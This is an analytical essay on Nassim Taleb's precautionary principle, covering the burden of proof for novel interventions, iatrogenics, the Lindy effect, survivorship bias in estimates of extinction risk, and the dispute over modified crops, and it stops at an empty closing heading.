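# Taleb's burden of proof on unnatural and novel interventions

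## What Taleb proposed in 2012 and how the 2014 paper narrowed it

In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability and risk, set out the rule that anyone proposing a new food, drug or technology must show that it is safe, rather than others having to show that it is harmful. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues kept the rule but applied it in full only to actions that could destroy a whole system beyond recovery.

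Rules of this kind are called the precautionary principle. A well-known version appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The declaration does not specify who must produce the evidence, which is the part Taleb cares about.

### The rule and the courtroom

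In chapter 21 of *Antifragile*, which is mostly about medicine, Taleb writes that "what Mother Nature does is rigorous until proven otherwise", whereas "what humans and science do is flawed until proven otherwise". He uses "natural" to mean whatever has come through a long process of trial and error, as opposed to the newly designed. Natural things get a presumption of soundness, so they are treated as safe enough until evidence shows otherwise. Chapter 20 introduces a related idea, the Lindy effect, in which the expected remaining life of a non-perishable thing, such as a book or a tool, grows with its age.

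Taleb's rule takes its form from criminal law. A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal court the prosecutor bears it, so a jury that cannot tell whether the defendant is guilty must acquit. Taleb gives nature the defendant's presumption of innocence, but he presumes that human interventions are harmful until someone proves otherwise.

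The burden is reversed mainly because a trial concerns an act that has already happened, whereas the harm from a new product may still lie ahead. Taleb's example is trans fat. Early doubters were asked "Do you have evidence?", and they could not have had any, because the harm took decades to become apparent. Farnam Street's *Genetically Modified*, an essay that applies the passage to crops, makes the same distinction, saying that "innocent until proven guilty" works for past harm but fails when harm is slow to show. There is next to no long-term evidence when a product first goes on sale, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The product stays on sale until the harm surfaces if critics bear it, but is held back if the maker does.

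A second reason criminal law presumes innocence is that convicting an innocent person seems worse than letting a guilty one go. Taleb needs a similar ranking of errors, in which accepting a harmful novelty is worse than refusing a good one. The book bases this ranking on the typical bad intervention, which has small, visible benefits and large, delayed, hidden harms. This describes trans fat well enough, but not insulin for a diabetic, who would die quickly without it. A rule that treated the two cases alike would be hard to defend, so Taleb distinguishes them with two principles about medical harm.

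### The two principles of iatrogenics

Iatrogenics is the harm that treatment does to patients, and Taleb extends the word to harm from any well-meant intervention. His first principle of iatrogenics is that "we do not need evidence of harm" to call a drug or another unnatural procedure dangerous. The principle applies to procedures that add something. Taleb prefers *via negativa*, which means reducing risk by taking something away.

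Taleb illustrates the principle with a story from an emergency room. When a doctor advised him to put ice on his badly swollen nose, Taleb asked for statistical evidence that ice helps. He reasoned that swelling is the body's own response and that anyone who overrides it should have a reason. The doctor found the request absurd given how swollen the nose was. Taleb searched later and found no compelling evidence that the ice was worth applying. The story doesn't show that ice does harm, but Taleb's argument doesn't require that, because the burden of proof was on the doctor, who proposed the intervention.

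The first principle makes better sense as a statement about exposure than as a statement of fact. Read as fact, "dangerous" would be wrong, since plenty of new procedures turn out to be harmless. Elsewhere in the book Taleb asks whether a random medicine will harm the reader, answers that it probably will not, and then asks whether the reader would swallow it anyway. Airport staff likewise search passengers they do not believe are terrorists. Both decisions depend on how large the loss could be and how little caution requires, not on a belief that the loss is likely.

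The first principle alone would rule out most of medicine, but the second permits much of it. Taleb writes that "the iatrogenics is in the patient, not in the treatment". Benefits rise nonlinearly with the severity of the illness, so the very ill should accept risks that the nearly healthy should refuse.

Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, uses high blood pressure as the worked example. He puts a patient's chance of benefiting from treatment at about 5 percent when the pressure is mildly raised, 26 percent when it is high and 72 percent when it is severe. (The book's figure for the mild case is 5.6 percent, or one patient in eighteen.) He assumes that the risk of harm is the same at every level of severity. If, for illustration, the drug did a comparable harm to one patient in ten, treating a hundred patients would harm ten and help five or six if their cases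 were mild, or 72 if they were severe. Patients would do better without the drug when their chance of benefit was below 10 percent, a threshold somewhere between mildly raised and high pressure.

The Incidental Economist's *In praise of the NNT* shows the same contrast using the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a treatment for one of them to benefit. Preventing one stroke over five years requires treating 167 patients with mild hypertension but only 13 with moderate hypertension, which correspond to cuts in absolute risk of 0.6 and 8 percentage points. A drug that removed two-fifths of everybody's risk would produce those cuts if the mild patients started with a 1.5 percent chance of a stroke and the moderate ones with 20 percent. The pattern appears wherever a treatment removes a roughly constant share of a risk that is much higher for some patients than for others,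 so it does not require any unusual property of the drug.

The assumption that harm stays constant is weaker. Very sick people often tolerate drugs badly, and if harm also rises with severity, the breakeven point moves. The second principle then holds only if the benefit rises faster than the harm, which doctors would have to check for each treatment.

Medicine and law reached a similar position without Taleb. In American product liability law, *comment k* defends the sale of the rabies vaccine despite its high risk, because the disease leads to a dreadful death. It extends the defence to some new and experimental drugs whose safety cannot be assured, provided that the available experience justifies selling them. *Victims of drug-induced harms* (2026), an editorial in the drug bulletin Prescrire International, starts from the premise that no drug can be assumed to be risk-free. It accepts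 a risk of serious side effects only where the untreated illness would do serious harm, the drug has been shown to work, no better option exists, and the patient has, as far as possible, understood and accepted the risk.

Together, the two principles make the burden of proof a sliding scale. In *Why Doctors (And Everybody Else) Should Read Books by Nassim Taleb*, on The Health Care Blog, the radiologist Saurabh Jha argues that a screening test, which doctors give to people who feel well, should face a much heavier burden than treatment for a blocked main artery of the heart. Jha would make the burden heaviest for guidelines and policies, because the error in a mistaken standard grows with the number of people who follow it. Jha cites the campaign to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", which in this account fed the opioid crisis. The 2014 paper makes a similar argument about scale but takes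 it much further.

### Eighteen treatments that went wrong

Taleb and colleagues append a table of eighteen interventions whose harms came to light after the interventions had spread. Half are treatments that doctors have largely or wholly abandoned. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks. Diethylstilbestrol, which doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, caused tumours in the daughters of women who took it. It is probably the best example of the delay that worries Taleb, because the victims were not yet born when their mothers took the drug. The other half remain in use for their benefits. These include antibiotics, which promote resistant bacteria, and hospitalization, which exposes patients to infections and medication errors.

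According to Taleb and colleagues, every item on their list had passed best-practice testing before its wide use. That overstates the testing of lobotomy, which surgeons took up before randomised trials became a normal part of medicine, and it is unclear what such testing would mean for "obsessive hygiene", another item. The study they cite for the excess deaths from encainide and flecainide, two drugs for irregular heartbeat, is a placebo-controlled trial, so in that case controlled testing exposed the harm.

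A larger problem is that the table lists failures without the number of successes, so it gives no failure rate. Eighteen failures would justify deep suspicion of the next new treatment if they came from thirty treatments, but not if they came from several thousand. Taleb and colleagues do not say how many treatments came into use over the same period and did what their makers promised. The treatments still in use count somewhat against a blanket presumption of guilt, since doctors prescribe them despite knowing the harms. The table does establish that serious harm can get past testing and surface years later, so an absence of evidence of harm does not prove safety. But it does not show how heavy the burden of proof on the next drug should be.

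Taleb and colleagues concede that most of the harms in the big drug recalls were local, not systemic. They write, "Our concern here isn't mild iatrogenics, but the systemic case". By that standard, the 2014 rule doesn't cover most of the entries in their own table.

### Thin tails, fat tails and the four quadrants

The 2012 rule has no such boundary, and Taleb applies it to matters as small as ice packs and breakfast. His own rule for drinks is to "drink no liquid that is not at least a thousand years old", which allows wine, water and coffee but excludes soft drinks. He is especially scornful of orange juice.

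The 2014 paper bases its rule on the kind of harm an action could cause. Systemic harm spreads through the connections of a whole system instead of staying local, and ruin is a loss from which the system cannot recover, such as extinction. If an action could cause both, Taleb and his colleagues argue that it should not be taken without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and they put the burden of proof on those who propose it. They call this the non-naive precautionary principle. In all other cases, precaution remains one consideration among several. Their example is smoking, where there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive. That case deserved weight but did not have to be decisive on its own.

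The 2014 paper separates the two domains by whether their randomness has thin tails, where no single event dominates the total, or fat tails, where one extreme event can. Taleb (2013) illustrates both in *How Things Gain from Disorder*, a talk at Stanford. If the heaviest person on the planet is added to a thousand randomly chosen people, that person makes up about 0.3 percent of the total weight, and with ten thousand people the share falls to 0.03 percent. His fat-tailed example is a portfolio of options that pay out only after extreme price moves. Over 57 years of trading, a single day accounts for between 80 and 99 percent of the portfolio's lifetime variation, so someone who studied all the other days would know almost nothing about it.

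The formal version in the 2014 paper draws the line at what mathematicians call subexponential distributions. Take two independent positive quantities X₁ and X₂ from the same distribution, and let x be a very large threshold. The distribution is fat-tailed in this sense if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows.

The 2 comes from the two ways to reach an enormous sum, since either the first quantity or the second can be enormous. If two strangers together own two billion dollars, almost certainly one of them is a billionaire and the other is not. If two strangers together weigh 300 kilograms, it is more likely that both are heavy. Weight has thin tails, and with tails of this sort the ratio grows without limit.

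Connections between the parts of a system turn thin tails into fat ones. Many small, independent shocks average out, as the central limit theorem describes, but shocks that reinforce one another do not. Taleb and colleagues point to the financial crisis of 2008, when firms that had grown dependent on each other failed together after decades of calm data. Combining the two distinctions gives four quadrants. The policies below come from Taleb and colleagues, and the cases are added to illustrate their account.

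| Exposure and tails | Policy | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| I. Local, thin tails | Safe | Crossing a road |
| II. Systemic, thin tails | Safe, with calculated risks | Small natural variations across the biosphere |
| III. Local, fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | A trader who can lose a fortune in seconds |
| IV. Systemic, fat tails | The precautionary principle applies | Modified crops, as Taleb and colleagues see them |

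The axes are less independent than they appear in the grid. If interdependence produces fat tails, a systemic exposure will tend to move from the second quadrant into the fourth, and the harder task is to tell when it has. Antibiotics show the difficulty. Taleb and colleagues exempt them, along with vaccines, for lack of systemic risk, "provided the scale remains limited to the local". But the side effect their table lists for antibiotics is resistance, and resistant bacteria spread from place to place.

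The 2014 rule covers fewer cases than the 2012 one, but it is stricter. In 2012 Taleb asked anyone who would override nature for a compelling justification, and under his second principle a large enough benefit could supply it. Within the fourth quadrant, the 2014 rule requires near-certainty of safety whatever the benefits, because Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss that no finite gain can offset. A dying patient may therefore try an untested drug, but a society in trouble may not adopt an untested technology that could lead to ruin, however much good it promises.

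The 2014 paper keeps almost all of Taleb's earlier trust in nature's record. Taleb and his colleagues grant that nature may not have found the best solution to any given problem, and they say nobody needs to think nature is benign. They rely on the size of the sample, because life has survived trillions of variations over about three billion years.

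## What long survival is evidence of

The size of that sample matters only if long survival is evidence of safety. Taleb's best-known reason for thinking so is the Lindy effect, which *Antifragile* presents with little mathematics. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) supplies some of the missing mathematics, assuming that lifetimes follow a power law.

### How the Lindy effect works

Suppose that the share of books still in print at age t is

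S(t) = (m/t)^a,

where m is the youngest age the formula covers and a is a fixed exponent. Statisticians call this a Pareto law. The chance per year that a book of age t goes out of print is the speed at which S(t) is falling, divided by S(t), which comes to a/t. A book's yearly risk therefore halves each time its age doubles. Its mean remaining life is the area under the survival curve beyond t, again divided by S(t). That comes to t/(a − 1), provided a is greater than 1.

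With a = 2, a book 50 years in print has about a 4 percent chance of disappearing in the coming year, and its expected remaining life is 50 years. If it reaches 100 years, the risk falls to 2 percent and the expected remaining life rises to 100 years. But the mean is a poor forecast for any single book, because a few titles that last for centuries pull it up. Half of the 50-year-old books will be gone within 21 years. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the mean and the median remaining life cannot both equal a thing's age. The median equals the age only when a = 1, and the mean is then infinite.

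Some things don't gain life expectancy as they age. A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying every year, so its lifetime is exponential and its expected remaining life doesn't depend on its age. A person's yearly risk of death rises exponentially in later life, so their expected remaining life shrinks. In *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021), a post on his website Fooled by Randomness, Taleb distinguishes these cases by taking the expected total lifetime of things that have reached age K and dividing it by K. As K grows, the ratio stays above 1 for Pareto lifetimes (it is 2 for the books) but falls to 1 for human lifetimes. Exponential lifetimes are the borderline, where expected remaining life is constant. Taleb leaves open whether the lifetimes of people past 100 are exponential, with perhaps two years left at either 100 or 120.

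Only case-by-case study can show which things follow the Pareto pattern. Taleb limits the Lindy effect to non-perishable things, but Ord notes that many insects, frogs and grasses, which are perishable, also show it over much of their lives, because most die young and the survivors have better prospects. Taleb (2019) said in a talk at Google that the effect "doesn't work for all domains".

### Sturdy from the start, or sturdier with age

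*Antifragile* concludes from the effect that "The robustness of an item is proportional to its life!" Old things can be more robust on average without having grown tougher by surviving shocks. Suppose that half of a thousand restaurants have a 20 percent chance of closing each year, the other half have a 1 percent chance, and these chances never change. The average risk in the first year is 10.5 percent. After twenty years, nearly all the riskier restaurants have closed, the safer ones make up about 99 percent of those left, and the average risk has fallen to about 1.3 percent, although no individual restaurant has become safer.

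Ord shows that the same thing happens when the variety exists only in our beliefs. If something has a constant but unknown yearly risk of failure, and every value up to some maximum seems equally likely at first, each year it survives makes the high values less likely. Our estimate of its remaining life then grows roughly in proportion to its age. This can hold even for things that are wearing out, as long as their risk rises no faster than a power of time. "Antifragile things can be Lindy, but so can fragile things", Ord writes. A later model of Taleb's, which Ord describes, also doesn't assume that things get tougher with age. In it, each thing's robustness moves up and down at random, and the thing fails when its robustness falls to a set minimum. Things that have lasted are probably far above that minimum, and their median remaining life is three times their age.

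This weakens the case for Taleb's burden of proof less than it may seem to. Presuming that an old thing is sound requires only that it is probably one of the sturdy ones, and there is good reason to think so because weaker things tend to disappear over time. But Taleb has no assurance that the old thing has become better at withstanding shocks, which would matter if it met one larger than any in its past.

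### From lasting to being safe

The Lindy effect predicts only that a thing will last. To get from there to safety, the argument needs further premises, which can be set out like this:

1. The thing has lasted a long time, so it will probably go on lasting.
2. It would not have lasted if it did serious harm to the people who live with it.
3. The conditions under which it lasted still hold.
4. The record is a fair sample, with no failures missing from it.
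5. The record is long enough to rule out the harm that worries us.

Smallpox is a counterexample to the claim that lasting things are harmless. It infected people for well over a thousand years, and its severe form killed about three in ten of those who caught it. It was natural in Taleb's sense, and in 1796, when Edward Jenner tested his vaccine, the Lindy effect would have predicted a long future for it. Vaccination was a novel intervention whose mechanism nobody yet understood, and it ended smallpox by 1980. The virus had lasted because it spread well despite the suffering it caused.

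Taleb can fairly answer that a presumption gives way to evidence, and people had plenty of evidence against smallpox. Bloodletting is a harder case for him. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years, and the practice seemed to work because many patients recovered anyway. Trial and error removes a harmful custom only when people can connect the harm to it. The slow, hidden harms that Taleb fears most in new products are therefore also the most likely to survive in old ones.

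Natural selection can similarly leave serious harms in place. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg discuss a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the incidence of diarrhoea in childhood. They explain that selection favours a gene with one large benefit to fitness and one smaller harm. Dementia after the childbearing years reduces fitness very little, however much it matters to the patient.

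The premise is weaker still for ideas. Taleb surmises in his online notebook *Opacity* that whatever works in psychology must have an antecedent in the classics, or it will not replicate or generalise. But astrology has classical antecedents too. A long-lived idea has kept its appeal, perhaps because it is true, or perhaps because it is flattering, memorable or impossible to check.

Long survival under old conditions can also be a poor guide to what will happen under new ones. A strong appetite helped people when food was often scarce, but now it promotes obesity. Taleb and colleagues give the example of diseases that cross from animals to people. A pathogen tends to become milder in a host species it has lived with for a long time, because a host that dies quickly cannot pass it on. The same pathogen can be deadly in a new species.

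### The failures nobody is left to record

A record of survival may also leave out the failures. Nobody lives on the planets where life died out, so every observer looks back on an unbroken history of life, however dangerous that history was. Taleb and colleagues argue that nature must have thin tails at the scale of the planet because otherwise "we would not be here today". That is true, but anyone able to make this argument must be on a planet where life survived, whether the odds were excellent or terrible.

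*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show why survivors tend to underestimate catastrophic risk. To take invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe strikes half of a thousand Earth-like planets, and observers later evolve on a tenth of the stricken planets and on all of the spared ones. Observers then live on 550 planets, only 50 of which have the catastrophe in their past. Judging from these planets' histories, they would put the probability of the catastrophe at 9 percent, when it was 50 percent.

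Taleb and colleagues concede that mass extinctions occur over millions of years, and that they indicate "there are fat tail events that can affect the global biosphere". They treat these as rare exceptions, in which the effects of meteor impacts or volcanic eruptions spread through the air and oceans, although they add that cascades of linked extinctions may have played a part. Life as a whole survived every time, but more than 99 percent of all species that ever existed are gone. Because the survival of life in general is compatible with the loss of nearly everything alive at a given moment, humanity's own record is better evidence of whether humanity is safe.

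### How much a clean record proves

If something has the same chance p of failing in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect is therefore consistent with a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand people harmed among a million users.

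The formula helps explain an apparent contradiction in the 2014 paper. Taleb and colleagues say that nature's record is highly statistically significant because its sample is very large, yet they also say that many trials of a new technology without ruin do not show that the next trial is safe. Both claims can be right if nature's n is enormous and the technology's is small. But Taleb and colleagues go too far when they say that systemic changes need a very long history before a lack of harm can "carry any weight". The bound shrinks steadily as n grows, so even a short record is weak evidence of safety.

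Nature's sample size is also easy to overstate. If nothing has ended life in three billion years, the yearly risk of that happening is below about one in a billion, and counting the trillions of variations within those years doesn't lower that bound. The bound also isn't corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which life survived. It applies to all natural events taken together, so it isn't evidence that a particular mushroom is safe to eat.

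Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply this kind of reasoning to our species in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and ask which rates would make humanity's survival to date too unlikely. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

| Record used | How unlikely the record would be at a higher rate | Bound on the yearly risk |
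|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Less than 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Less than 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | Less than 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 |

The 3/n rule gives a 200,000-year bound of about 1 in 67,000, between the first two rows. The model has no Lindy effect for a single species. A species a million years old faces the same risk as a new one, and its age only helps us estimate that risk.

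Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also test whether their estimate is biased because lineages that die out early leave no one to study the record. They suppose that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before anyone could study it, and they model the timing of that step in four ways. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds weaken by less than a factor of two, even when it would normally take billions of years. This is because, if extinction had been very likely, the few lineages that developed science before dying out would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history behind them, so a long history is still evidence of a low risk.

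This defence fails if the step always takes close to 200,000 years, because every observer would then see a long record no matter how high the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since it requires near-certainty that science could not have come early. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. That makes an earlier start believable but does not prove that one was likely.

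Their other checks use evidence that does not depend on our own survival. Fossil estimates of mammal extinction go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within the bounds from our own species' record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Counting all eighteen mass extinctions of the past 541 million years gives a rate of only about one every 30 million years. One estimate puts large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which is more often than the strictest bound would allow if each wiped out humanity, but people were thriving in South Africa before and after the biggest eruption of the past two million years.

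None of this covers risks our ancestors never faced. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound. The record for new technologies is also short. Humanity has lived with industrial technology for about 250 years, which by the 3/n rule limits the yearly risk of extinction from it to about 1.2 percent. That is a very weak guarantee, though it is not evidence that the risk is anywhere near so high.

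The natural record can occasionally provide evidence that something new is safe. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers whether particle accelerators might set off a disaster. Cosmic rays already cause collisions that could trigger the same disasters, at a rate at least a thousand times higher than accelerators do. The paper estimates that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most once in a billion years, so the yearly risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. Calling an invention "unnatural" therefore does not settle whether its dangerous part has been tried before, which is what matters.

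### Is this an appeal to nature?

An appeal to nature infers that something is good or safe merely because it is natural. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, attributes some of the principle's attraction to a "false belief that nature is benign". Taleb and colleagues quote the phrase and reply that they rely on nature's record without deriving from it how things ought to be. They argue that the naturalistic fallacy concerns ethics and so doesn't apply to their claim, which is statistical.

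The reply answers the charge that Taleb and his co-authors confuse facts with values, because inferring from a track record is an ordinary empirical argument that would work equally well for a bridge. But an appeal to nature can also be a factual mistake, when someone infers safety from naturalness without checking what the record covers, and they are more vulnerable to this criticism. Nature's record is good evidence that familiar natural processes seldom end all life. It does not support their further claim that nature is probably "smarter than our technology", since a process can avoid ruin for three billion years and still be bad at preventing pain, hunger or dementia.

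In *Fragile Reasoning in Nassim Taleb's "Antifragile"*, Stolyarov attacks the 2012 book from a transhumanist position, which favours using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He accuses Taleb of conflating the natural with the desirable, of ignoring medicine's success against smallpox and other diseases, and of praising an evolutionary process that has wiped out about 99.9 percent of species. He adds that traditional rules may go further than they need to, and that even if religious fasting does some good, nothing shows that the inherited schedule is the best one.

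The complaint about fasting fails because a presumption of soundness means only that something is presumed safe enough, not that it is presumed best. The accusation of conflating the natural with the desirable is harder to dismiss. Stolyarov quotes Taleb's statement in *Antifragile* that attempts at immortality leave him with "deep moral revulsion". That is plainly a judgement about how people ought to live, and no track record supports it. So the defence in the 2014 paper fits that paper's argument better than it fits the book.

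Stolyarov also rightly points out that what passes for ancient wisdom may be a recent generation's version of an old practice, altered along the way by rulers and ideologies. In that case the practice has been tested for less time than its reputation suggests, and the n in the calculation should be smaller.

### When evolution's result can be improved on

Bostrom and Sandberg think trust in nature is sound within limits. They argue that anyone who proposes to enhance the human body should face what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They recognise three kinds of good answer.

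The first is that the tradeoffs have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce but is trivial for people with plenty to eat. A drug that gave us more mental energy but burned more calories could therefore benefit us today, even though it would have harmed our ancestors.

Another answer is that evolution selects for reproduction, which isn't the standard we judge things by. Most people consider contraception a great benefit even though it prevents reproduction.

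Evolution may also have been unable to reach the better design. Biology cannot make titanium bones. Sometimes a species is stuck because every small step makes things worse. A smaller appendix is more prone to inflammation, so selection may keep an organ that we would be better off without. In other cases there has not been enough time. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a calculation that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent would take about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 percent of copies of the gene to 50 percent. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been under selection for only 5,000 to 10,000 years and has not reached everyone, so people without it can benefit from a lactase pill.

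When none of these answers fits, EA Forum's *Evolution heuristic* describes the result as a presumption against the intervention. This resembles Taleb's burden of proof, but the proposer can overcome it by explaining why evolution left room for improvement, without waiting for centuries of use. Bostrom and Sandberg also accept other evidence, such as animal studies or long experience with the treatment, even when nobody understands the evolutionary background. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), compares the idea to Chesterton's fence, G. K. Chesterton's advice not to clear away a fence until you know why somebody put it there. It adds that we can more reasonably hope to beat evolution as technology advances.

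Drugs that keep people awake are a case where the test gives an incomplete answer. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions that scientists poorly understand, so it remains unclear whether cutting it is safe, and Bostrom and colleagues advise caution. The same test applies to Taleb's swollen nose. If swelling helps the tissue heal, the ice is a mistake, but if it mainly guards against dangers that a modern patient no longer faces, the doctor may have been right.

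## Why the risk of ruin is said to shift the burden, and the dispute over modified crops

An evolutionary explanation of the kind Bostrom and Sandberg accept would not satisfy Taleb and colleagues when a whole system could be lost. Their argument for a stricter standard mostly does not depend on trusting nature. It has five steps:

1. Ruin is irreversible. A gambler who has lost everything cannot return to the table.
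2. Small risks of ruin, taken again and again, make ruin almost certain.
3. Ruin does harm for all future time, so its cost is effectively infinite.
4. Evidence of ruin arrives only with ruin itself, when it is too late to act.
5. So the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes an action that might cause ruin.

### How small risks add up

If an action has a probability p of causing ruin each time and society repeats it n times independently, the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 10 percent after 1,000 repetitions, 63 percent after 10,000 and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues add that whatever makes one such risk look reasonable will do the same for the next. They conclude that we should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

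That conclusion holds only if the risks keep coming and don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first is 1 in 10,000 and each later one is half the one before. The chance of ruin can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, and

1/10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 1/5,000.

However many of these risks society takes, the total stays below 1 in 5,000. Ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the sum of the risks grows without limit, and even then it may take absurdly long. For example, the sum of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 30,000 and so on grows without limit, but the number of risks society would have to take before the chance of ruin reached one half has about 3,000 digits.

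The accumulation argument is therefore a good reason to judge policies instead of single acts. It would support a fixed limit on the total risk a society may run, which is less drastic than a ban on every risk. A society would still face some risk if it refused a gamble. The strictest upper bound that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall put on natural extinction risk was 1 in 870,000 a year. If the true figure were that high, a single 1-in-10,000 gamble would add as much risk as 87 years of ordinary existence. That is a serious drawback, but we can compare it with others.

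### What an infinite cost does to the comparison

Taleb and colleagues rule out such comparisons because any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected harm. But then a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin is as bad as an even chance, and doing nothing is infinitely bad whenever it carries any chance of ruin. If an asteroid were approaching and the only defence were an untested device that could itself cause ruin, using the device and waiting would both have an infinite expected harm. The claim that the potential gains are "necessarily finite" is also wrong, because if losing the future is an infinite loss, anything that makes that loss less likely has infinite value.

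Taleb and his co-authors avoid some of this by treating certain risks as practically zero. They judge from nature's record, for example, that scratching one's nose will not end life on Earth. Elsewhere, though, they say that even a probability we expect to be zero produces infinities if we are uncertain about it. By that standard, nose-scratching is infinitely dangerous too. Once they ignore probabilities below some threshold, they need to show that the risk from modified crops is above it.

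One repair is to minimise the chance of ruin first and consider other benefits only to break ties. This gives the sensible answer about the asteroid, but it would require sacrificing any amount of human welfare to cut the risk by one in a trillion. A better repair is to treat the harm of ruin as enormous but finite. If ruin would be a million times as bad as the technology is good, we should accept the technology only when its chance of causing ruin is below one in a million. The burden of proof stays very heavy, but the proposer knows what risk threshold to meet. However, this makes the size of the benefit matter, contrary to the 2014 rule.

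### Uncertainty and the Russian roulette fallacy

Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of climate models is a reason to do more about climate change, though people who distrust the models often conclude the opposite. Greater uncertainty widens the range of possible outcomes to include more ruinous ones and more very good ones, but the good ones can't undo a ruin that has already happened.

Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin lies five standard deviations below the average, so the chance of ruin is about 1 in 3.5 million. If our uncertainty doubles while the average stays the same, ruin is only 2.5 standard deviations away and its chance rises to about 1 in 160. With fat tails, the chance is usually substantial even before the uncertainty doubles.

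This is a sound reply to anyone who takes uncertainty as a reason not to worry. It helps less in choosing between two uncertain options, because it applies to both. A farmer who doesn't know how existing crops will cope with a hotter climate has reason to worry about keeping them as well as replacing them.

Taleb and colleagues also reject a clean record as proof of safety, calling this the Russian roulette fallacy. If a revolver has 1,000 chambers and one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before each pull, ten pulls will pass without a shot 99 percent of the time, so they hardly help us tell this gun from an empty one. Taleb and colleagues make the same point about the potatoes and tomatoes that Europeans brought from the Americas without an ecological disaster. They are right that a few successes prove little. But the analogy starts with a gun that we know to be loaded, while the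 dispute is over whether modified crops could cause ruin at all.

### The risks of standing still

Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that it leads to paralysis. There are risks on all sides, so a strong version of the principle forbids inaction and regulation as well as innovation. Taleb and colleagues answer a simpler version of this objection, that anyone who accepts their rule should be afraid to cross the road. They reply that the rule doesn't apply because a road accident kills one person and does not spread. This answers the objection for everyday risks, but not for cases where acting and waiting could both end in ruin.

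According to the University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, Read holds that the advocates of an action must show that its risk of ruin is zero, provided that some alternative carries no such risk. This condition keeps the rule from condemning every option, but the rule gives no guidance when every option is dangerous. For those cases the 2014 paper recommends *via negativa*, or removing the source of danger, on the grounds that adding a countermeasure is likely to create new dangers. This is reasonable for pollution, which we can stop producing, but it doesn't help with an asteroid.

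In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester raises a further objection, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, that our existing knowledge may also contain errors that could destroy civilisation, and that we can find them only by inventing and criticising new ideas. Forrester's example of an inherited danger is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60 percent of Europe's population.

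The statistician Andrew Gelman is more sympathetic. He is wary of arguments from "the burden of proof" and "scientific near-certainty" because they resemble what he calls a one-sided bet, in which someone counts only the gains or only the losses. But he agrees that correlated risks, such as global war, deserve different treatment from uncorrelated ones, such as car crashes, even when the average number of deaths is the same. If a million people each run a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, we should expect one death on average. The average is also one death if there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them die together, but only this second risk could wipe out the community. Gelman's point supports giving systemic harm extra weight, but not infinite weight.

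Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, proposed the opposite default. Under his proactionary principle, the freedom to innovate is valuable enough that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict a technology, and they must count the opportunities that would be lost. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business* (2016), reply that taking risks in this way would keep adding uncertainty until ruin was practically certain. Their reply relies on the accumulation argument, so it works only if innovation does not reduce other risks as fast as it adds new ones. More's default, in turn, suits mistakes that we can correct, but critics would not have evidence of ruin until it was too late to act.

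### Whether anyone could meet the burden

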